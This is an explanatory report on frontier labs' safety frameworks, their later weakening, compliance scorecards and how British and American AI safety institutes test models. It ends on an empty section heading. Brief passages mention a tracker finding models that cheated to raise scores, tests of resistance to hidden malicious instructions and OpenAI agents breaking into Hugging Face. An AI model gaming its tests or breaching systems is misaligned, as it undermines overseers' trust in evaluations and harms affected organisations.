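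OpenAI was the clearest of the three about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would review the evidence and make a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide, and could do so without the group's recommendation. The board could reverse the decision. One month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then lost their seats. The new board could formally overrule him, but its directors had reason to hesitate.

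Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven "Critical Capability Levels", two of them in biology. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, but had not yet specified which of them it would apply to each capability. If a model reached a warning point too early, Google DeepMind would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This was a much looser promise than Anthropic's. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that a response should weigh a model's overall benefits against its risks, and that stronger safeguards might slow innovation.

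*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* was an early critique on an online forum. The testing schedule partly supports this criticism. Google DeepMind planned a safety buffer of at least sixfold and aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute. With the minimum buffer and the same figures as before, a model that showed no warning signs at 9.9 units might not be tested again until 59.4, almost exactly where the danger begins. However, the company called the framework exploratory, thought the risks were beyond the models of the time and gave itself until early 2025 to put it into practice.

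All three labs have since rewritten their frameworks substantially. For example, the second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds only for high and critical capability, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its notes on safety levels in an appendix.

### Requests and promises, 2021 to 2025

Governments and companies took turns, as the dates show.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
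|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission | Proposed the AI Act |
| 21 July 2023 | White House and seven companies | Announced voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy on the 19th |
| September 2023 | UK technology secretary | Asked leading companies to publish safety policies |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies | Published their answers to the UK |
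| 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Signed an order that made developers of the largest models report safety tests |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Published its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, at the Seoul summit | Promised to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Companies, at the Paris summit | Reached the deadline for those frameworks |

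The European proposal came more than two years earlier, but the Commission sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models only later. The proposal shows that a government was willing to regulate AI in 2021, but not that anyone in Brussels was then planning for a model that could help make a biological weapon.

The White House commitments of July 2023 were closer to the later frameworks. Biden's officials obtained them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also agreed to protect the models from theft, make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do. But they did not set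 capability thresholds or promise to stop if safeguards fell short.

Both early frameworks refer to this list. Anthropic wrote that its measures for existing models overlapped substantially with the White House commitments, so the new parts of its policy were the higher levels and the pause. OpenAI called its framework another way of meeting the commitments it had made in July. Anthropic also said its policy was in the spirit of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and of a framework that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

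Britain's technology secretary then asked for policies of this kind. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published theirs the next month, shortly before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine practices for such policies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which means managing risk as a company's systems become more capable. Others included testing, security for the models and reports of weaknesses.

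The UK government offered its list of AI safety practices as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and said that it was not policy that anyone had to enact. Officials acknowledged that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into practice. In its response to the government, OpenAI described a policy it was still writing, which became the Preparedness Framework two months later.

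Google DeepMind later used the British term, saying in May 2024 that its framework followed the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling. The company published the framework days before a second AI summit, in Seoul, and planned to discuss it there, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

At Seoul the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France, setting out when severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In eight months, governments had turned one company's pause commitment into a shared promise, including among companies that had previously shown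 little interest in making such a commitment. Four more companies signed up later.

As the deadline approached, Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework, dated 4 February, and OpenAI (2025) issued an account of its voluntary commitments on 7 February, a few days before the Paris summit opened. By November, Bengio and colleagues had counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which had announced theirs that year.

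By then the American government, at least, had turned away from AI safety, as Vance's speech in Paris showed. No government had set a penalty for missing the deadline, and by December 2025 METR counted only 12 published frameworks, although 20 companies had promised one.

### Who moved first

Whether labs moved before governments depends on what counts as government action. If only a binding law on catastrophic risk counts, the labs were well ahead, since the EU's duties for the most capable models took effect only in August 2025. If a request counts, the White House was two months ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic was the first to write down thresholds and a promise to stop, although METR takes credit for introducing the concept, and Anthropic's acknowledgements support this.

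Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that no government had asked for a pause commitment in 2023, and that British officials adopted a design companies were already using. But Britain had announced its summit in June, Congress was holding hearings, and a company that offered its own rules that autumn had a good chance of influencing everybody else's. The policy could have served that purpose even if Anthropic was sincere about it.

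The case is weaker for OpenAI. It already had a plan for a framework when it answered the British request, and it credited earlier policies of this type, so competition with Anthropic may have mattered as much as pressure from ministers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. Google DeepMind was later still, and adopted a government's term for its approach. Meta and xAI published frameworks only in 2025, after promising governments they would.

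A framework that a company publishes at a government's request is weaker evidence of caution than one it publishes unprompted, and the later frameworks vary in what they include. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests in only seven. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all three. xAI's had thresholds and conditions for halting release, but no conditions for halting development and no timetable for its tests.

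Meta's framework is weak in a different way because it based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a strict reading, a model would not cross a threshold if a competitor's model already offered the same help, an excuse Anthropic had ruled out in 2023.

Governments got more companies to write risk frameworks but could not make them write good ones. The increase in frameworks is only loose evidence of government influence, since models were also becoming more dangerous in 2025 and companies had more reason to prepare anyway. Still, only three companies had published a framework in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and the promise made there is the most obvious reason why companies such as Naver and G42, which are not well known for AI safety, have one.

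Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no agreed method for deciding how much risk is acceptable, or for linking a model's abilities to the harm it might do, and that this affects even the best frameworks. Companies therefore show how much risk they will accept mainly through the responses they choose, such as closer monitoring or a delayed release, and seldom justify that level with measurements of harm.

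### From promise to legal duty

In 2025 governments began to turn frameworks into obligations. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to METR, companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

California went further with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to have a safety policy. Bengio and colleagues listed similar efforts elsewhere, including South Korea's Basic Act on AI and the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, but thought it was too early to judge whether they would work.

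In California, a large developer that violates its own risk framework now breaks the law, whereas in 2023 a company that did so risked some embarrassment. But the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds, which it must describe along with how it assesses them. Because a strict framework is easier to violate than a lax one, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less.

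## How well frontier labs kept their safety promises

Frontier labs have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep, and have loosened several that might have been very burdensome. Three studies have tried to score how well the labs kept their promises. They relied largely on what the companies chose to publish, so they are better for ranking the labs than for judging how safe any of them is. The cases where a promise came due, or where a company rewrote one before then, are more informative.

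### Pledges to the White House

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined them later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. The eight commitments were too loosely worded to check directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. For example, the pledge to study AI's risks to society became four questions, on whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children.

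A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. xAI was not scored because it never signed.

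Some points were easy to earn, which raised the scores. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to a body that shares safety information because they had joined a consortium run by the US safety institute. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, though many of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

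Companies differed more on the harder indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks on the White House's list, and only they had agreements that let the US safety institute examine their models directly. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Meta's zero matters less because the company gave away the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Their other figures support 17%, since three companies met two of the three indicators and only two others can have met one, for a total of eight points out of 48.

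A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero under this method, even though there can be good security reasons for secrecy. Except for the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House obtained public promises but set up no way to monitor them, so nobody can say whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

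### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored how much companies promised in the 12 frameworks they had published since the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance). A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

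Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. xAI scored lowest of the five main labs, at 16% overall and only 5% for treating risks. Cohere, a smaller developer, came last with 8%.

These marks are not just the result of holding a young industry to the standards of an old one. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, since boards, auditors and risk officers are already well established. The gap between actual scores and this benchmark was smaller for risk analysis, where the best existing answers would earn only 39% and the necessary methods may not exist yet.

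Two of the low scores are hard to excuse. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers write reports without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of AI was 6%, although this is the danger the heads of several labs have warned about most.

The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, so a threshold set too high to catch anything would still earn marks. Google DeepMind (20%) scored just below Meta (21%), partly because its framework relied on discretionary wording. Broader rankings place Google DeepMind above Meta. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

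A low score is also different from a broken promise. A lab that delivers eight of ten promised safeguards is probably safer than one that promises only two and delivers both, even though only the second kept all its promises. Some companies did break their promises outright. Stelling and colleagues name France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the Seoul signatories that had still not published a framework.

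### The grades of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the three studies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources and partly from a questionnaire that five of the nine answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew with letter grades, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

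Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed, and Mistral came last. Mistral's result is some evidence against the idea that strict governments produce careful companies, because it is the leading AI developer in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law.

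| Lab | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Score for its framework, 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Three different methods put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, and xAI did worst of the five labs in every assessment that scored it. The order of the labs is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Even the leaders did badly on the most severe risks, and no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. None had run controlled experiments on whether the models under review helped people to cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished after some period of broad use inside the company.

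The index can mislead in several ways. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators depend on the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own safeguards.

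The six areas also count equally, so harms to today's chatbot users affect the overall grade as much as plans for keeping control of future systems. Those harms are serious, but most are not the severe risks at issue here. The evidence stops in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before several labs accepted delays in the following months. The Future of Life Institute was still showing the summer edition on its website in early December.

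Scores can also fall because an index changes its questions or the companies it covers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average in another index, run by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, fell from 58 to 40 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. The researchers found that companies were disclosing less about their training data and computing power. But they had also added new indicators and included xAI, which scored 14, for the first time.

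Tests of the models themselves are a useful check on studies that grade documents. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models did so 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models ranked first at resisting hidden malicious instructions. These results broadly support the index's grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but suggest that a single grade for Google is rather crude. The cheating test covered only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little.

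### Safeguards that arrived on time

The best evidence that the frameworks affected labs' conduct comes from two releases in 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards of its third safety level, which it had never applied before. It applied them because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. It added classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block help with biological and similar weapons, and tightened its defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic thereby kept its promise, first made in 2023, to have such safeguards in place before releasing a model that needed them.

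Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed its policy so that the security standard for this level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change may have corrected an unrealistic requirement, or it may have removed an obstacle to the launch. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment, and that this matters most when the change comes shortly before an important release.

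OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution and switched on the safeguards its framework required at that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI could have waited for such evidence, so it deserves some credit for the rating.

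Neither company had to give up a product. They paid for engineering and extra computing, and their new filters presumably annoyed some legitimate biologists by blocking their questions. These burdens were real but fairly small. The two cases show that a framework can work when the safeguards are ready in time, but they don't show what either company would have done if the safeguards had been six months late.

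Anthropic also reported meeting one of its newer goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe a plan to build an internal method of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for such weaknesses for rewards. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. The company set this goal, had moderate confidence of meeting it, and judged the result itself.

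### Late documents and looser wording

Publishing a safety document with each major model is one of the easier promises to keep, but two labs failed to do so in 2025. One was Google, which had promised the White House such reports in 2023. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card, a summary of the model and its tests. Google said the March version was experimental. That is a weak excuse for a model that anybody could use, but Google did publish the card about three weeks later.

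xAI's record was worse. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final one within three months, and missed the deadline by more than three months. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its own framework committed it to sharing test results, as Stelling and colleagues record. The February draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI issued the final version in August, those thresholds were gone. METR, which counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, was crediting the ones that remained.

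Four of the five labs rewrote a framework in ways that reduced what it required of them.

| Lab and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The argument that a model is safe "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
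| Anthropic, February 2026 | Must "temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | Pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe" |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before lowering a requirement, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause more defensible than an unconditional exemption, but OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met them.

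Google DeepMind's revision had a similar effect and attracted less attention. According to Stelling and colleagues, the new version, unlike the old one, allows the company to justify releasing a model by how much risk it adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The company also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw the policy and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The old threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example, which the new version omits.

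Some of these changes may have been improvements in practice, since a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal procedures. The researchers could not check this, and neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published clear reasons for the changes.

At least one lab has since begun to revise its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI started revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring of its models added about 20% to its computing overhead. That is a substantial sacrifice for a company short of computing power, but OpenAI made it after a serious failure, when it had to show that it was responding.

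### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's safety levels originally "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, less than two and a half years after making it.

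TIME reported that under the new version, the company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic were in second place, it would have no duty to wait, however dangerous its model. The Future of Life Institute's graders said the change replaced a unilateral pause with the mere "consideration" of one, dependent on competitors. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

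Anthropic replaced the pledge with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which get outside review. It also now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update the policy has had. These measures let outsiders see more of what Anthropic is doing, but they do not oblige it to stop.

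Whether Anthropic broke a promise is disputed. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now regard all such commitments by labs as worthless. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change from inside the company, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The defence is accurate, since an earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic publicly admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

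That clause was easy to overlook, though, and Anthropic had benefited from the impression that it was binding itself. The author concedes that readers could easily get that impression. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the policy when it withdrew the promise, so the promise had not delayed any model. Judged by what Anthropic gave up to keep it, the 2023 pledge was weaker evidence of caution than it seemed at the time.

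### "If competitors are blazing ahead"

The labs' main defence is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

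Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its tests often neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, and a rule that requires stopping at a fixed line works badly in such cases. The security needed at higher levels may be beyond any one company, because it means keeping out a determined state's intelligence service. A company that commits to a standard it cannot meet must either stop for good or break its promise, and it is more honest to admit this in advance.

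The argument about competition has some force, because no government had offered to make the other labs wait. The rules on safety frameworks in California and the EU did not require labs to pause at a common threshold, and the US federal government was pushing against such rules. The argument rests on the same assumption as the original case for building frontier models, that a worse group will otherwise build them first.

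But accepting this defence means accepting that self-restraint has serious limits. A pause commitment is meant to hold a company back when competition pushes it forward. If the company can drop the commitment because of competition, the commitment applies only when it isn't needed. thezvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

These conditions also mean that a reckless release by xAI, which has the weakest framework of the five labs, could loosen the rules at the other labs one after another. OpenAI may lower its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may compare the risk of its model with the risk competitors already pose, and Anthropic need not wait unless it is ahead. Each lab would be acting within its published policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw this as an incentive for a collective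 race to the bottom.

On a more generous reading, a company that says "I will stop if you do" is at least open to an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the first half of 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. However, the Future of Life Institute found that each of these offers depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that all could verify. Nobody said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

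Some of the labs' later behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint alone is pointless. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 the six-week wait before training its next model, it had also accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" to its launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No pledge required this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and notes his admission that a lab can influence the industry's standards from second place.

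If that is right, losing the lead hurts Anthropic but does not destroy its reason for existing, and the company could have kept a pledge to pause for a limited time. The old pledge had no time limit, and an open-ended stop is much harder to survive than a six-week delay. Anthropic could have chosen an intermediate promise, such as an unconditional delay of a fixed number of weeks when safeguards are late, but it did not.

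The labs now treat the problem as one for governments or joint rules to solve. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's case that a lab holding back on its own can fall behind, and that common thresholds would let each company know what its rivals had to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The phrase "or required" is close to what Wheeler and other critics had said for years about voluntary promises.

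Anthropic has also promised a policy on the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company accepted in October that rules on releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. The new policy would partly fill the gap Anthropic opened in February if it includes at least one limit that applies regardless of what rivals do.

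## Government safety institutes before and after their renaming

When labs ask for outside checks on their models, they need evaluators who have the skill to examine a frontier model and no stake in selling it. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute for this work around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both institutes' names lost the word "safety" in 2025, and their records have differed since. Britain's AISI kept testing for severe risks and publishing the results. America's CAISI also kept testing, but a year after its renaming the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

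### Unequal budgets and no power to compel

The British government built AISI from a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. It appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and recruited researchers from labs and universities. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its remit, as they did in 2025. The Biden administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory in the Commerce Department that mostly works on measurement and technical standards.

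CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026), which implies that AISI has around $80 million. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of the British one, so relative to national income the United States spends about a sixtieth as much on its institute. The shortage predates President Trump, as Congress gave the institute no more than $10 million for its first year. Other American agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), also examine models, but their spending on this is not public.

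Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release if the tests go badly. AP contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. They don't need the manufacturer's permission because they can buy a car from a dealer. An unreleased AI model exists only on the developer's computers, so a government tester needs either the developer's consent or a law requiring access. Testers need neither for open-weight models that have been released.

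### How a voluntary pre-release test works

A developer and the institute sign an agreement before testing begins. The American institute announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but neither announcement included Meta.

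The developer then gives the testers an unreleased model. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers use that version to learn what the model can do and the ordinary version to learn how well the safeguards hold.

Next, the testers set the model tasks and compare its results with those of models already in use. Some tests are sets of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, developed with the American institute. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. More worryingly,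 the models usually still answered when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Testers keep such questions secret because models can learn a widely circulated test, which makes their scores meaningless.

In other tests the model has to act. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, one test AISI uses, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers let each model try ten times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also count the steps it completes, since a model that gets halfway is more dangerous than one that never gets in.

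Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told AP that checking the end result is not enough when testing agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Testers will notice the mistake only if they read the full record of the agent's actions, which takes far more work than marking answers.

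Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides whether to change the model and when to release it. In the United States, experts from several agencies may take part in the testing, sometimes on classified systems. Under the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order, agencies may also ask for up to 30 days of access to the models they consider most capable of cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

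The developer therefore controls when the testers see a model, for how long, and what happens as a result. Labs have reasons to cooperate, since government testers may know things about weapons and attackers that a company cannot legally find out, and a lab can tell its customers that the government has examined its model. But testers who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to avoid offending that company.

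### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would also partner with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

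Ten days later, Kyle (2025) added in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would handle, for example through a programme that supports work against discrimination by AI.

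Kyle said in Munich that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and he told MPs that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", as recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This was not entirely accurate. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would look at every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. Bias was part of the original remit, even if Hogarth was right that the team had concentrated on security from the start. Dropping it matters to people whom a biased system treats unfairly, but it is weak evidence of how seriously Britain takes the severe risks at issue here.

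Loss of control, the concern most closely associated with the word "safety", is a more useful test because a government that wanted to please Washington that month had a reason to drop it. Kyle, the minister who removed "safety" from the name, did not mention loss of control in Munich, but he did in his letter to Onwurah the same month. Citing Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

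On the day of the announcement, the British government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into public services and encourage economic growth. AISI tests Anthropic's models, so the government became a partner of a company it was also examining.

### America's change from safety to innovation

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, officials first planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier in the year, when the administration was shrinking many agencies.

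In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, adding that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". His complaint is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, since it had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

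Lutnick's list of tasks was less dramatic than his speech, though it did include some new ones.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A criminal misuse team, closer work with defence scientists, a leading role in testing models from any country | Comparing American AI with that of "adversaries", looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems, resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
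| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech | Any mention of loss of control, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Kept | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, concern about the models themselves | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, voluntary agreements with developers, a place within NIST |

The last American addition was for CAISI to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This is the most awkward addition for a testing body, because CAISI had to examine American companies' products and promote them at the same time. Kyle also talked about growth, but he did not ask AISI to defend British companies against foreign regulators.

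A week later Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, repeated to NIST's advisory committee that CAISI would remain part of NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). It was still there in the autumn of 2026, when it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had required officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

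### What AISI found in 2026

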